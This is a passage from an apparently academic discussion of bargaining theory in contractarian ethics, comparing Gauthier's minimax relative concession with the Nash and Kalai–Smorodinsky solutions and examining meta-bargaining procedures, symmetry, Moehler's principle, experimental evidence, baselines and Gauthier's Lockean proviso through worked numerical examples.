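Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit Eric van Damme with first studying what happens when bargainers favour different solutions. In van Damme's procedure, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each party proposes a rule and demands what that rule would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every outcome that gives either party more than that party demanded. They then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes and repeat.

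The parties can propose only rules that are Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and risk sensitive. Under a risk-sensitive rule, a party never does worse when their opponent is more risk-averse. Both Gauthier's rule and the Nash solution meet all four conditions.

Suppose Ann proposes Gauthier's rule and Ben proposes the Nash solution. Ann demands 61.5 and Ben demands 40, which is more than they can have together. They then rule out outcomes that give either of them more than they demanded, so the most Ann can claim falls from 100 to 61.5, and the most Ben can claim falls from 50 to 40. Gauthier's rule now gives Ann only 55.2. The Nash solution still gives Ben 40, because (50, 40) is still available and still has the largest product of gains. Over the next two rounds Ann's demand falls to 52.5 and then 51.2, and it keeps falling towards 50, while Ben's stays at 40.

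Van Damme proves that the Nash solution is the only admissible rule that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If Ben proposes it, Ann cannot gain by proposing a different rule. If both proposed Gauthier's rule, they would agree immediately on (61.5, 30.8), but Ben could gain by switching to the Nash solution.

The result depends on discarding the outcomes above each demand. This lowers the parties' ideal payoffs, which affect Gauthier's rule but not the Nash solution. Anyone who agrees with Gauthier that ideal payoffs matter would object to a procedure that lowers them after every round.

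The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure and got a different winner, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Naeve-Steinweg (1997) points out in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* that both procedures have flaws, including inefficiency. If Ann proposed the Nash solution and Ben proposed Gauthier's rule, van Damme's procedure would give them the 50 and 30.8 they demanded, although (50, 40) is available. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) corrected this flaw in van Damme's procedure, and the Nash solution still won. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) corrects it in Chun's procedure, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still wins. A preference for efficient procedures therefore gives no reason to choose one winner over the other.

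The treatment of incompatible demands can favour Gauthier's rule. Suppose that whoever demands the larger share of their full claim has to reduce the demand until the two are compatible. If Ann demands 61.5% of her claim and Ben demands 80% of his, Ben has to come down to 61.5%, which gives him 30.8. Each party can then guarantee their payoff under Gauthier's rule by proposing it, and Ben gains nothing by proposing the Nash solution. If the procedure compared demands in units of utility instead of shares, a party could guarantee their equal-gains payoff in the same way. Naeve-Steinweg offers a further modification of Chun's procedure under which only the equal-gains solution is always an equilibrium.

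Ann and Ben would therefore disagree about the procedure for choosing a rule for the same reason they disagree about the rule. In Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's bargaining game, too, one detail determines the winner: whether players can revise their claims.

### Compromises between rules

Perhaps Ann and Ben could compromise between the rules they prefer. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, propose a procedure that improves the baseline in stages until it reaches the frontier. One way is to guarantee each party the smaller of the payoffs the two proposed rules would give them. This would guarantee Ann 50 and Ben 30.8. The part of the frontier above this new baseline is straight, so Gauthier's rule and the Nash solution both select its midpoint, (55.8, 35.4).

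Another compromise is the continuous Raiffa solution. The parties move up from the baseline in tiny steps, and at each step they gain in proportion to the most each could still gain. Steinerberger calculates that, when payoffs run from 0 to 1, this solution is never more than about 0.21 from the Nash solution or 0.19 from Kalai–Smorodinsky. It would give Ann and Ben about (57.2, 34.2). Ann prefers this to (55.8, 35.4) but Ben doesn't, so they would have to bargain over which compromise to use.

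*Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) describes a procedure that leads to yet another compromise. Two players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. Self-interested players always reach an efficient compromise that depends on measuring both players' preferences on a common scale. Gauthier wanted to avoid such comparisons, so his contractors would need a further reason to adopt the procedure.

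Some rules may survive because they are easy to maintain, whatever led people to adopt them. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) models societies in which people can impose outcomes that violate a bargaining norm, but only at a cost. Tatur looks for the outcomes that are easiest to sustain as part of a norm that everyone will want to follow. Depending on the technology he assumes, these are the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else. On this account, people would have good reason to keep to Gauthier's rule in some circumstances and to a different rule in others.

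### The Archimedean point

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier also argues for the rule from impartiality. He imagines an ideal chooser who selects principles for a society without knowing which of its members she will be, a standpoint he calls the Archimedean point. Her choice has to be acceptable from every position, rather than a gamble on being one person or another. Gauthier argues that she would therefore select the same principle as rational bargainers.

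If this is right, Gauthier's rule is both rational and impartial. But an impartial chooser could also select a different outcome. Suppose she has an equal chance of being Ann or Ben and cares about her relative benefit. If she maximizes her average, she chooses the Nash solution, (50, 40), which gives her an average of 65% of her possible gain, compared with 61.5% under Gauthier's rule. If she wants the worse of the two positions to be as good as possible, she chooses Gauthier's outcome, (61.5, 30.8). Neither choice favours Ann or Ben, so the difference must come from her attitude to risk.

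Gauthier avoids the first choice by not letting the person choosing from the Archimedean point gamble. But if she has to find an outcome that Ann and Ben could each rationally accept, she first needs to know what rational people would accept. Gauthier takes that from his account of bargaining, so the argument from the Archimedean point does not support the rule independently.

The argument also brings Gauthier close to the single-person choice he had criticized in Rawls and Harsanyi. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Hampton thinks Gauthier becomes more like Rawls here, because Gauthier's chooser evaluates each form of society by who she could be in it rather than by who she is.

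In 1988 Gauthier defended hypothetical agreement by appealing to stability. He argued that people who know what they would have agreed to, apart from the accidents of their actual society, will lose their commitment to institutions that violate that agreement. Uzan-Milofsky replies with a dilemma. If the parties to the agreement are real people, their society has already shaped the preferences with which they judge it. If they set those influences aside, they are choosing from behind something like a veil of ignorance and no longer bargaining as people who know who they are.

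Gauthier had argued that the ideal chooser would favour the market, but that year he also conceded that her choice depends on how different economic systems work in practice. Impartial reasoning about how to divide the gains would therefore not be enough for her to choose between institutions.

### Whether rationality requires symmetry

The philosopher John Thrasher argued in 2014 that bargaining theories of justice depend on a symmetry condition they cannot justify. If two people in identical positions are dividing $100, symmetry requires that each get $50. Nash's and Gauthier's theories both need some such condition to reach a unique answer. Thrasher argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint that does not follow from rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting objection is that contractarians are not entitled to use it.

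In Nash's demand game, demands of $70 and $30 are an equilibrium, as are demands of $50 each. The parties' preferences and options do not determine who should get the $70, but a convention could, for example by giving the larger share to whoever arrived first.

Dropping symmetry also affects problems that are not symmetric. Nash's other conditions then allow the parties to maximize a weighted product,

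(x₁ − d₁)^α · (x₂ − d₂)^(1 − α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A weight of 1/2 gives Ann and Ben the Nash solution, but a weight of 2/3 gives them (66.7, 26.7). The other conditions do not determine the weight, so a theorist who rejects symmetry needs another way to choose it.

In 2015 the philosopher Johanna Thoma defended symmetry without relying on moral assumptions. She argues that whether symmetry is justified depends on what question contractarians are asking. In ordinary negotiations, a deadline, losses from delay or the order of offers can give one party an advantage. Gauthier's contractors arguably face no such restrictions, since they are free to decide how to bargain and lose nothing by waiting. The person offered $30 can keep refusing as easily as the person demanding $70, so neither gets an advantage from the procedure.

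This answers the objection that symmetry must be a moral assumption, but it relies heavily on costless bargaining, which gives the parties no obvious reason ever to agree. Thoma also acknowledges that her argument describes what people must believe once they have agreed. It does not show that their beliefs must converge on one particular division.

Even a complete defence of symmetry would not help Gauthier against Nash, whose solution satisfies it too.

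### Moehler's principle for severe conflicts

The philosopher Michael Moehler tries to avoid these difficulties by making a more limited claim. In *Minimal Morality* (2018), he applies his contractarian principle, the Weak Principle of Universalization, only when people have no shared morality or convention for settling their conflict and are prepared to use violence. The principle gives each person at least a minimum standard of living, if there are enough goods, and divides anything above this minimum according to bargaining power.

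In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) explain that Moehler's principle is a modified version of the Nash solution. Suppose Rowan and Collins are fighting over $100. A fight would destroy $40 and leave Rowan with $55 and Collins with $5. The Nash solution gives each of them half of the $40 they save by not fighting, on top of what a fight would leave them, so Rowan gets $75 and Collins $25. If each needs $30 to live on, Moehler's principle first raises Collins's starting point to $30. They then split the remaining $15 equally, which gives Rowan $62.50 and Collins $37.50.

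Moehler defends the minimum by arguing that someone who cannot meet their basic needs has an incentive to take what they can by force. He claims that following his principle is the only rational strategy for people who prefer almost any peaceful settlement to violence.

Messina and Wiens turn this argument into a formal game in which Rowan and Collins each choose one of three principles: give everything to Rowan, give everything to Collins, or follow Moehler's principle. If they choose the same principle, they divide the money by it; otherwise they fight. In a single round, Moehler's principle is the only peaceful agreement that neither has a reason to abandon. Collins would rather fight for $5 than let Rowan have everything, and Rowan would rather fight for $55 than let Collins have everything.

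This result depends on the short list of options. If Rowan and Collins could also choose the Nash division of $75 and $25, they would both prefer it to fighting, so that agreement would be stable too. The same is true of any division that gives Rowan more than $55 and Collins more than $5. Fighting can also be stable, because if each insists on everything, neither can gain by changing alone.

If the game is repeated, Rowan and Collins could also agree that Rowan takes everything three times out of four and Collins takes everything the fourth time. Rowan would average $75 and Collins $25, and if both are patient enough, the threat of a return to fighting would keep them to the arrangement. Collins would average less than $30, so this arrangement also violates the minimum that Moehler thinks peace requires.

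Messina and Wiens conclude that a valid argument for Moehler's principle needs assumptions beyond the standard conception of instrumental rationality. They also reject the weaker claim that the principle is rationally justified as an alternative to the Nash solution. They argue that rationality alone offers too little support, so restricting the theory to severe conflicts does not solve the problem.

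### How Gauthier changed his mind

The first criticism Gauthier accepted concerned larger groups. In 1991 the economists Wulf Gaertner and Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert showed that, for any number of parties, his reasoning should lead to a lexicographic version of the rule. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he accepted that the rule needed "at least some modification", but objected that both versions leave out how the parties produce what they are dividing.

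Gauthier made a much larger concession in "Uniting Separate Persons" (1993). After hearing Rubinstein speak at a conference, he accepted that what he had written about bargaining "is simply undercut by the non-cooperative approach", which derives agreements from the moves that the parties can make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a shift from minimax relative concession to the Nash solution. The passages that Uzan-Milofsky quotes are slightly more qualified. In them, Gauthier says that defending his rule as a bargaining outcome would require showing that it coincides with the Nash solution in the circumstances of the social contract, and he leaves open whether it does. He still had reservations about independence of irrelevant alternatives.

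Minimax relative concession and Nash's solution agree when the frontier is a straight line between the parties' best outcomes, as in the example of Jane and Brian's party. They also agree when rescaling makes the problem symmetric, as it does for Adelaide and Ernest if their frontier is a quarter of an ellipse. These two examples from *Morals by Agreement* therefore give no reason to prefer minimax relative concession to Nash's solution.

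To defend the rule in this way, Gauthier would have to argue that the social contract resembles these examples more than it resembles Ann and Ben's problem. This is plausible if people can transfer benefits to one another at a constant rate, but less plausible if some of them value additional benefits less as they receive more, or if some goods are hard to transfer.

In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), Gauthier abandoned the bargaining framework. A review of *Rational Deliberation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as judging the orthodox theory of rational choice "mistaken" and holding that a theory of Pareto-optimality and cooperation should replace it. The parties are now rational cooperators who do not want to leave any benefits of cooperation unused, and they choose by maximin proportionate gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same calculation for this principle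 as for the 1986 principle of maximin relative benefit, so Ann again gets 61.5 and Ben 30.8.

The new justification avoids Binmore's objection that Gauthier had not specified a bargaining process. Gauthier no longer has to predict what two utility maximizers would agree to, so it does not matter that they reach the Nash solution in Rubinstein's model. Still, an interest in Pareto-optimality gives Ann and Ben a reason to reject (50, 25), which wastes possible gains, but not (50, 40). To choose between the efficient outcomes, they also have to care about the smallest proportion that anyone receives. That may be a reasonable way for people to cooperate as equals, but someone who wants only to maximize their own utility has no reason to adopt it.

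Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with Gauthier that the orthodox theory of rationality cannot justify maximin proportionate gain. Gauthier keeps the principle by changing the theory, but Moehler looks for another principle within the orthodox theory.

### What people do when they bargain

Experiments can test whether Gauthier's rule stands out to ordinary people, though they cannot show what ideally rational contractors would do. In 1975 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen paid pairs of people to bargain face to face. In the first of three conditions, each pair divided a dollar, and every pair split it equally. In the second, one person could receive no more than 60 cents, and every pair still split the dollar equally. If utility is linear in money, the equal split is the Nash solution, whereas Gauthier's rule would give the capped person 37.5 cents and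 the other person 62.5 cents.

In the third condition, each pair divided 60 chips, worth two cents each to one person and one cent each to the other. Gauthier's rule and the Nash solution both give each person 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. Every pair instead gave the first person 20 chips and the second 40, so each received 40 cents. The second condition therefore counts against Gauthier's rule, and the third counts against both solutions. People seem to have compared their gains in money, which scale invariance does not allow. However, equal division of money was easy to apply in this experiment because everyone knew what the chips were worth to the other person.

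An experiment by John Duffy, Lucie Lebeau and Daniela Puzzello compared the Nash solution with Kalai's proportional solution, which divides gains in a fixed ratio. Buyers and sellers negotiated over how much of a good the seller would produce and how much money the buyer would pay. When buyers had enough money, the results suggested equal bargaining power. When buyers had too little, the agreements fitted the proportional solution much better than the Nash solution. Steinerberger cites the experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than to the Nash solution. It is evidence against the Nash solution, but with equal bargaining power the proportional solution requires equal gains, so the experiment gives little support to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same share of what it could have gained.

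People may also apply different standards depending on whether they see themselves as bargaining. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman's *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* addresses a conflict between many people's egalitarian intuitions and contractualist theories of moral judgement, which predict that people will take bargaining power into account. The psychologists suggest that the difference depends on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. If so, Gauthier cannot assume that people who accept a division in a negotiation will also think it fair as a general principle.

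The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf studies how groups can learn a bargaining convention from repeated experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places his work among the dynamic approaches that have become more common in social contract theory. The convention a group learns can depend on its history. Suppose many people in Ann's position repeatedly meet people in Ben's. Anns can demand 61.5 or 50, Bens can demand 30.8 or 40, and incompatible demands leave both with nothing. An Ann does better by demanding 61.5 only if she expects more than 81% of Bens to demand 30.8, and a Ben does better by demanding 40 only if he expects more than 77% of Anns to demand 50.

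If everyone initially expects the two demands to be equally common, they all make the smaller demand at first. They learn from experience at the same rate, so the Bens reach their 77% threshold before the Anns reach their 81% threshold. The Bens start demanding 40, and the group settles on the Nash solution. But if the Anns initially believe 85% of Bens will demand 30.8, while the Bens expect most Anns to demand 61.5, the group settles on Gauthier's rule. In both cases, everyone responds sensibly to their experience, and nobody can gain by abandoning the established convention alone.

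## The baseline from which concessions are measured

Ann and Ben have so far bargained from a baseline of (0, 0). A different baseline can change their agreement more than a different rule would, so before they discuss concessions, each has a reason to dispute what would happen without a deal.

### How the baseline moves the outcome

Suppose Ann finds outside work that would give her 40 if the talks failed. The baseline is now (40, 0). Ann can still claim 100, but Ben can claim only 42, the most he can get while Ann gets at least 40. The line from the baseline to the new ideal point meets the frontier where

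0.7(x₁ − 40) = 80 − 0.8x₁,

which gives (72, 22.4). Ann gains 10.5 and Ben loses 8.4, although the agreements open to them have not changed. About a quarter of Ann's gain comes from the fall in Ben's claim, and the rest comes from her better starting point.

Now suppose that Ann has no outside work but can harm Ben, so that he would end up at −20 without an agreement. If no agreement can leave Ben below 0, the claims are still 100 and 50, and the rule selects about (66.7, 26.7). Ben is worse off than he was at (61.5, 30.8), but his relative concession has fallen from 38.5% to 33.3% because avoiding the harm now counts as part of his gain.

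Ann does better still with a worse threat. If she can push Ben's no-deal payoff down to −T, she gets

100(80 + T) / (130 + T),

which is 72.2 when T is 50 and approaches her full claim as T grows. The threat can even be one that would hurt her. If carrying it out would cost Ann 10 and leave Ben at −20, the baseline would be (−10, −20) and she would get 65.2.

The Nash solution also depends heavily on the baseline:

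| Baseline (Ann, Ben) | Minimax relative concession | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (61.5, 30.8) | (50, 40) |
| (40, 0), with Ann's outside work | (72, 22.4) | (70, 24) |
| (0, −20), with Ann's threat | (66.7, 26.7) | (62.5, 30) |

Once Ann has outside work, Ben would gain 1.6 by persuading her to switch to the Nash solution, but 8.4 by persuading her to keep Gauthier's rule and bargain from (0, 0).

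### Four possible baselines

Theorists have proposed at least four ways to fix the baseline:

- **No agreement:** what each party would get if the talks failed and everyone went on pursuing their own interests, by force if that paid. Buchanan starts here.
- **Threats:** what each party would get if both sides carried out the threats that most improve their bargaining positions. Harsanyi uses this baseline.
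- **No interaction:** what each party would have had without the others. Gauthier's proviso relies on this comparison.
- **Equal start:** what each party could do with an equal share of the available resources, whatever they hold now or could seize.

An equal start has to mean equal resources, because equal utilities would depend on the units in which we measure them. Ann's outside work belongs in both the no-agreement and the no-interaction baselines if she would have it whether or not Ben existed. Her power to harm Ben belongs in the threat baseline, but it belongs in the no-agreement baseline only if she would use it when the talks failed.

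### Braithwaite's musicians

The philosopher Braithwaite (1955) used a threat baseline to arbitrate between two neighbours, a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter, who disturb each other when they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives these utilities for Luke, the pianist, and Matthew, the trumpeter:

| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
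| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |

In Braithwaite's example, Luke and Matthew would each most like to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is for both to play, but Matthew dislikes silence even more than both playing, so he can threaten to play every evening unless Luke gives him good terms. Braithwaite used the outcome in which both play as the baseline.

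If Luke and Matthew take turns and Matthew plays on a fraction q of the evenings, Luke gets 1 − q/2 and Matthew gets (2 + 7q)/9. Measured from Braithwaite's baseline of (0, 1/9), their relative benefits are 1 − q/2 and (1 + 7q)/8. These are equal when q is 7/11, so under Gauthier's rule Matthew would play on 64% of the evenings. Under the Nash solution, which maximizes (1 − q/2)(1 + 7q)/9, he would play on 93%.

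Other baselines reduce Matthew's share:

| Baseline | Payoffs (Luke, Matthew) | Matthew's share under Gauthier's rule | Matthew's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | (0, 1/9) | 64% | 93% |
| Neither plays | (1/6, 0) | 56% | 69% |
| Each plays at random, in equilibrium | (3/8, 1/5) | 55% | 61% |

The last row uses the same kind of baseline as Gauthier's example of Jane and Brian's party. Luke stays silent with probability 1/10 and Matthew with probability 3/8, and neither can do better by changing only his own probability.

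The table also explains the gap that Uzan-Milofsky reports between the Nash solution, at 93%, and Gauthier's rule, at 56%. The Nash figure matches a baseline where both players play, and the Gauthier figure matches one where neither does. If both rules use the same baseline, the gap is between 6 and 29 percentage points.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes Matthew's larger share to his threat advantage, but that is only part of the explanation, because he gets more than half of the evenings under all three baselines. Luke also gives up less by listening. He gets half of his best payoff when Matthew plays alone, while Matthew gets less than a quarter of his best payoff when Luke plays alone.

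Matthew's threat would also hurt him if he carried it out. Once Luke is playing, Matthew gets 2/9 by staying silent and only 1/9 by joining in. His threat is therefore the kind that Gauthier thinks fully rational bargainers would ignore.

With an equal start, each musician would have half of the evenings, for payoffs of about 0.75 and 0.61. This outcome is already Pareto optimal, so the choice of baseline would settle the dispute and leave them nothing to bargain over. Rawls objected to the threat baseline on moral grounds, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice".

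### The proviso

Gauthier rejects both Buchanan's and Harsanyi's baselines because they let people keep what they gain by taking advantage of others. His alternative comes from John Locke, who held that someone who takes land or goods from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick had reinterpreted this condition, and Gauthier adapted Nozick's version.

Lehning's *Right constraints* (1990) quotes Gauthier's main formulation of the proviso, which "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". To decide whether Ann has worsened Ben's situation, we compare his situation with what he could have expected in her absence. If Ben is short of water and Ann refuses to share hers, she has failed to improve his situation but has not worsened it. If she takes his water, she has worsened it. The proviso allows her to do this only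 to avoid a loss to herself from their interaction.

In the running example, Ann can therefore bring her 40 from outside work to the bargain, but she can't use her threat to push Ben down to −20. If the 40 came from selling tools she had taken from Ben, she couldn't use that either.

Gauthier derives rights from this comparison. In Ben's absence, Ann could still use her own body and abilities but could not use his. She therefore gains nothing at his expense by using her own, but she would gain at his expense by forcing him to work for her. Each person therefore has an exclusive right to their own body and abilities. Someone who harms others must also compensate them fully, so the owner of a polluting factory cannot count money saved at the neighbours' expense as part of the owner's baseline. Full compensation leaves the victim with no net loss, and it may be less than the market price.

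Rights to land need a further argument, because an owner excludes others from something they could have used. Gauthier argues that private ownership can leave everyone better off than common use, because owners have a reason to make their land more productive and people can specialize and trade. The proviso permits large inequalities as long as each stage leaves nobody with less than they could have expected from the stage before.

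The comparison with absence gives an odd result for the musicians. If Matthew lived elsewhere, Luke could presumably play every evening and get 1, and Matthew could do the same without Luke. They can't both get 1 as neighbours, so no agreement could make both better off than they would be apart. The proviso forbids Matthew's threat, since joining in harms Luke without benefiting Matthew. But it does not determine who may play when each can avoid a loss only by imposing one on the other. Gauthier would need another way to fix the baseline in such cases.

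Rawls doubts that the comparison makes sense for a whole society. Lehning explains that Rawls does not want to estimate how well each person would have done outside society and adjust their benefits accordingly. People develop and use their talents through cooperation, so it is hard to say what a surgeon or a programmer could have earned without it.

### Masters and slaves

Gauthier needs to give self-interested people a reason to accept the proviso. He argues that cooperation without it tends to be unstable and to depend on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and unequal technologies. People who accept bad terms because of these conditions have no reason to keep to the terms once the conditions disappear.

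*Morals by Agreement* illustrates the argument with a story about masters and slaves. The masters pay for guards and whips that make the slaves suffer. Both groups could therefore gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves agreed to keep serving voluntarily. But once the masters dismiss the guards, the former slaves have no reason to continue serving them.

To see how this works, consider one master and one slave with the following payoffs, and suppose that they can transfer benefits at a constant rate:

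| Situation | Master | Slave |
|---|---|---|
| They never interact | 20 | 20 |
| The master coerces the slave | 35 | 5 |
| They bargain from the coercive baseline | 45 | 15 |
| They bargain from the no-interaction baseline | 30 | 30 |

Voluntary cooperation produces 60 in total, compared with 40 under coercion. If coercion sets the baseline, the rule divides the extra 20 equally, and both are better off than under coercion. But the former slave gets only 15 from this agreement and, once the guards have gone, could get 20 by leaving. The agreement was attractive only as a way of escaping coercion. If the baseline is instead no interaction, the former slave gets 30 and would lose 10 by leaving.

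The master can try to preserve the unequal agreement by keeping some guards in reserve. If this costs 5, the master gets 40 and the slave gets 15. The slave will then comply, because refusing would mean a return to coercion and a payoff of 5. Gauthier's claim that coercive bargains are unstable therefore depends on how much it costs to maintain the threat of coercion.

### Why the strong would give up coercive gains

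The legal theorists Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman ask why anyone who benefits from coercion would agree to a baseline that takes those benefits away. The master gets 35 by coercion alone and only 30 under the proviso, so coercion is better for him than the agreement Gauthier recommends. Other people may have good reason to want him to accept the proviso, but their reasons don't give him a reason to accept it.

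Gauthier replies that rational people would refuse to cooperate on unfair terms. As Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, a broadly compliant person joins any arrangement that leaves them better off than no cooperation, while a narrowly compliant person joins only if they get at least a fair share. Gauthier argues that broad compliance invites exploitation, because others can demand most of the benefit and still expect agreement. If everyone is narrowly compliant, nobody gains by making unfair demands.

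Kraus and Coleman answer that narrow compliance has a free-rider problem. The people who refuse unfair offers discourage exploitation, and everyone benefits from this, including those who would accept such offers. Koons represents the problem with two people who each choose a disposition. These are one person's payoffs:

| | The other is narrowly compliant | The other is broadly compliant |
|---|---|---|
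| Narrowly compliant | 2 | 0 |
| Broadly compliant | 3 | 1 |

Broad compliance is better whatever the other person does, so both choose it and get 1, although they could have had 2 each.

Koons repairs Gauthier's argument by having fair-minded people also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, and with anyone who deals with such people. In the revised game, two narrowly compliant people get 3 each, and either would fall to 1 by becoming broadly compliant. Two broadly compliant people get 2 each, and neither can gain by changing alone. Each disposition is now stable when both people share it, but both prefer the narrow one.

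This solves the free-rider problem, but it does not establish the proviso. As Koons points out, the same strategy can support any standard of fairness, including one that uses a coercive baseline. It also gives the slave little help, because refusing is much less useful against someone who can take what he wants by force than against someone who needs willing partners. By refusing an unfair offer, the slave can stop the master from moving from 35 to 45, but he can't take away the 35.

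### Whether a coercive baseline wastes resources

A better argument for the proviso is that, without it, a stronger position in the absence of agreement brings better terms, so everyone has a reason to spend resources on weapons and defences before bargaining. In Koons's example, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other. With a coercive baseline, one who preys alone gets 4 and the victim gets 1, so both prey and get 2 each. With a non-coercive baseline, predation uses up resources and brings no better terms, so neither preys and both get 3.

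Koons thinks this argument fails because a coercive baseline doesn't have to depend on actual preparations. The parties could base it on how each would have done in a conflict with only their natural strengths and weaknesses. The stronger person would still get better terms, but nobody would gain by buying weapons. Such a baseline would be hard to calculate, since people would disagree about who would have won. But Gauthier's baseline also depends on a situation that never happened, so he can't reject the alternative on that ground alone.

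Koons also considers a society with one strong but unproductive person and two weaker, productive people. On non-coercive terms, the strong person gets 2 and the others get 3 each. On coercive terms, the strong person gets 3 and the others get 1 each. If the two productive people joined forces and confined the strong person, they would get 2 each and the strong person would get nothing, so they can insist on the non-coercive terms. Koons concludes that this limits how much the strong person can claim but does not change the baseline. The example also does not show that power should be left out of the bargain, because the strong person yields only because the other two are stronger together.

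Bargainers can move the baseline by combining, without coercing anyone. In another of Koons's examples, three people each get nothing without cooperation and can each claim 4. Gauthier's rule gives everyone 2. If the first two form a permanent bloc before they bargain, each of them can get 1 without the third person and can claim 5. The rule then gives them 3 each and the third person 1.5. The proviso doesn't obviously prevent this, because the bloc leaves the third person no worse off than if its members did not exist.

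The baseline may matter less in a large society. Koons argues that as more people join, each additional person adds less to the total, and everyone's share approaches their marginal contribution, regardless of what they would have had in a state of nature. But this argument assumes that people bargain as individuals. If they can form blocs, as in his example, even a large society may divide into a few powerful parties, and their baselines will matter again.

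### Whether threats should count

Binmore opens his paper with Machiavelli's advice to study power as it is rather than as one would like it to be. He calls Gauthier's principles of bargaining "idiosyncratic" and wants to derive agreements from what the parties can do. Threats remain relevant on this approach, but a theorist has to explain why anyone would believe them, by showing that the person making a threat would have a reason to carry it out when the time comes.

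This standard rules out some threats that Harsanyi's baseline would include. Matthew would not play the trumpet over Luke's piano if it made his own evening worse, and Ann would not pay 10 just to harm Ben. But it does not rule out the master's threat, because the master does better by coercing the slave than by leaving him alone. Binmore's approach therefore supports Gauthier in excluding bluffs but not in excluding profitable force. It also requires an explanation of why people who can profit from force would obey the proviso before they have agreed to anything.

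The philosopher Paul Viminitz defends the no-agreement baseline. The case for it is that a person deciding whether to accept an offer needs to know what will happen if they refuse, and what they would have had if the other party did not exist makes no difference to that choice. The slave who refuses gets 5, not 20, so any offer above 5 gives him a reason to accept.

Gauthier answers with an argument from stability. Someone who accepts an offer because it beats their no-agreement payoff may still break the agreement later. When the guards leave, the slave's payoff without the agreement rises from 5 to 20, so an agreement that gives him 15 fails. Gauthier is right that people need a reason to keep an agreement as well as to make it. But a defender of the no-agreement baseline can accept this and calculate what each person could get by breaking the agreement later. If the master keeps guards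 in reserve, that calculation still favours him.

### Self-interest or a moral premise

Lehning argues that the proviso fits awkwardly into a theory of morals by agreement, because the parties never agree to it. Gauthier admits that rights are the starting point for agreement, not its outcome. Lehning suggests that Gauthier should have added an earlier contract in which the parties settle their rights before they bargain over the surplus. But that contract would need a baseline too. If the baseline reflected the parties' power, the strong would demand rights that preserved their advantage. Someone would have to justify a baseline that excluded power.

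Lehning also objects that Gauthier lets people bring their unequal physical and mental abilities to the bargain but not their unequal bargaining skill, an exception Lehning calls ad hoc. Gauthier could reply that a test of what is rational to accept should not depend on mistakes in negotiation. That is a reasonable defence of assuming equal bargaining skill, but it gives no reason to exclude superior force, which a perfectly rational person can have.

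Gauthier's argument from impartiality doesn't settle the choice of baseline either. He holds that the ideal chooser at the Archimedean point would adopt the proviso because she can benefit herself only by choosing terms that benefit everyone. But he measures benefit against what each person would have in the others' absence. Someone who measured it against an equal division of resources could use the same reasoning to support different rights.

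Whether one person takes advantage of another also depends on the baseline. Gauthier thinks Rawls's theory allows less talented people to take advantage of the more talented, whose abilities must serve to raise the position of the worst off. On Gauthier's reading, Rawls thinks talented people take advantage of others if they use their abilities only for themselves. Lehning considers this unfair to Rawls, who sees an exchange in which both sides receive compensation. But even Gauthier's version of the disagreement shows that we cannot use a ban on taking advantage to choose a baseline until we know what each person is entitled to keep.

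Uzan-Milofsky's charge that Gauthier builds morality into his premises seems generally right about the proviso. In some circumstances, however, self-interest is enough reason to accept it. If coercion brought the master only 25 and he could not afford to keep guards in reserve, he would do better with the 30 he gets under the proviso.

Uncertainty about who will hold power can also give the strong a reason to accept the proviso. Suppose the master can get 40 from an agreement backed by reserve guards, but a new technology might reverse his and the slave's positions and leave him with 15. If this happens with probability p, his expected payoff is 40 − 25p, which is less than the 30 he would get under the proviso when p is above 40%. If p is below 40%, he would need a moral reason to give up his advantage.

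## Mutual advantage and parties of unequal power

Gauthier's proviso keeps the gains from coercion out of the bargain, but the parties are still unequal because they have different talents, savings and needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that unequal natural abilities could let some people dominate others even if the bargain began without any domination. Neither Adelaide nor Ernest coerces anyone, yet the rule gives her ten times as much money as it gives him.

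### How the rule treats need

Rosa and Paul can divide $100 if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise they get nothing. Rosa is well off, and her utility is the number of dollars she receives. Paul is poor. His first few dollars buy food and later ones buy things that matter less, so his utility from y dollars is √y. He would accept $25 for certain in place of a 50% chance of $100, whereas Rosa would want $50.

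The rule equalizes their relative benefits:

(100 − y) / 100 = √y / 10

Under minimax relative concession, Paul gets about $38 and Rosa about $62. The Nash solution, which maximizes (100 − y)√y, where y is Paul's share, gives him only $33. The arithmetic is the same as in the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a risk-averse candidate, but here the party who gets less also needs the money more.

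An equal split would give Paul 71% of his possible gain in utility and Rosa only 50% of hers. By Gauthier's measure, Rosa would make the larger concession, so Paul has to give up money until they both have 62%. He ends up with less than half the money because even a small share gives him much of his possible gain.

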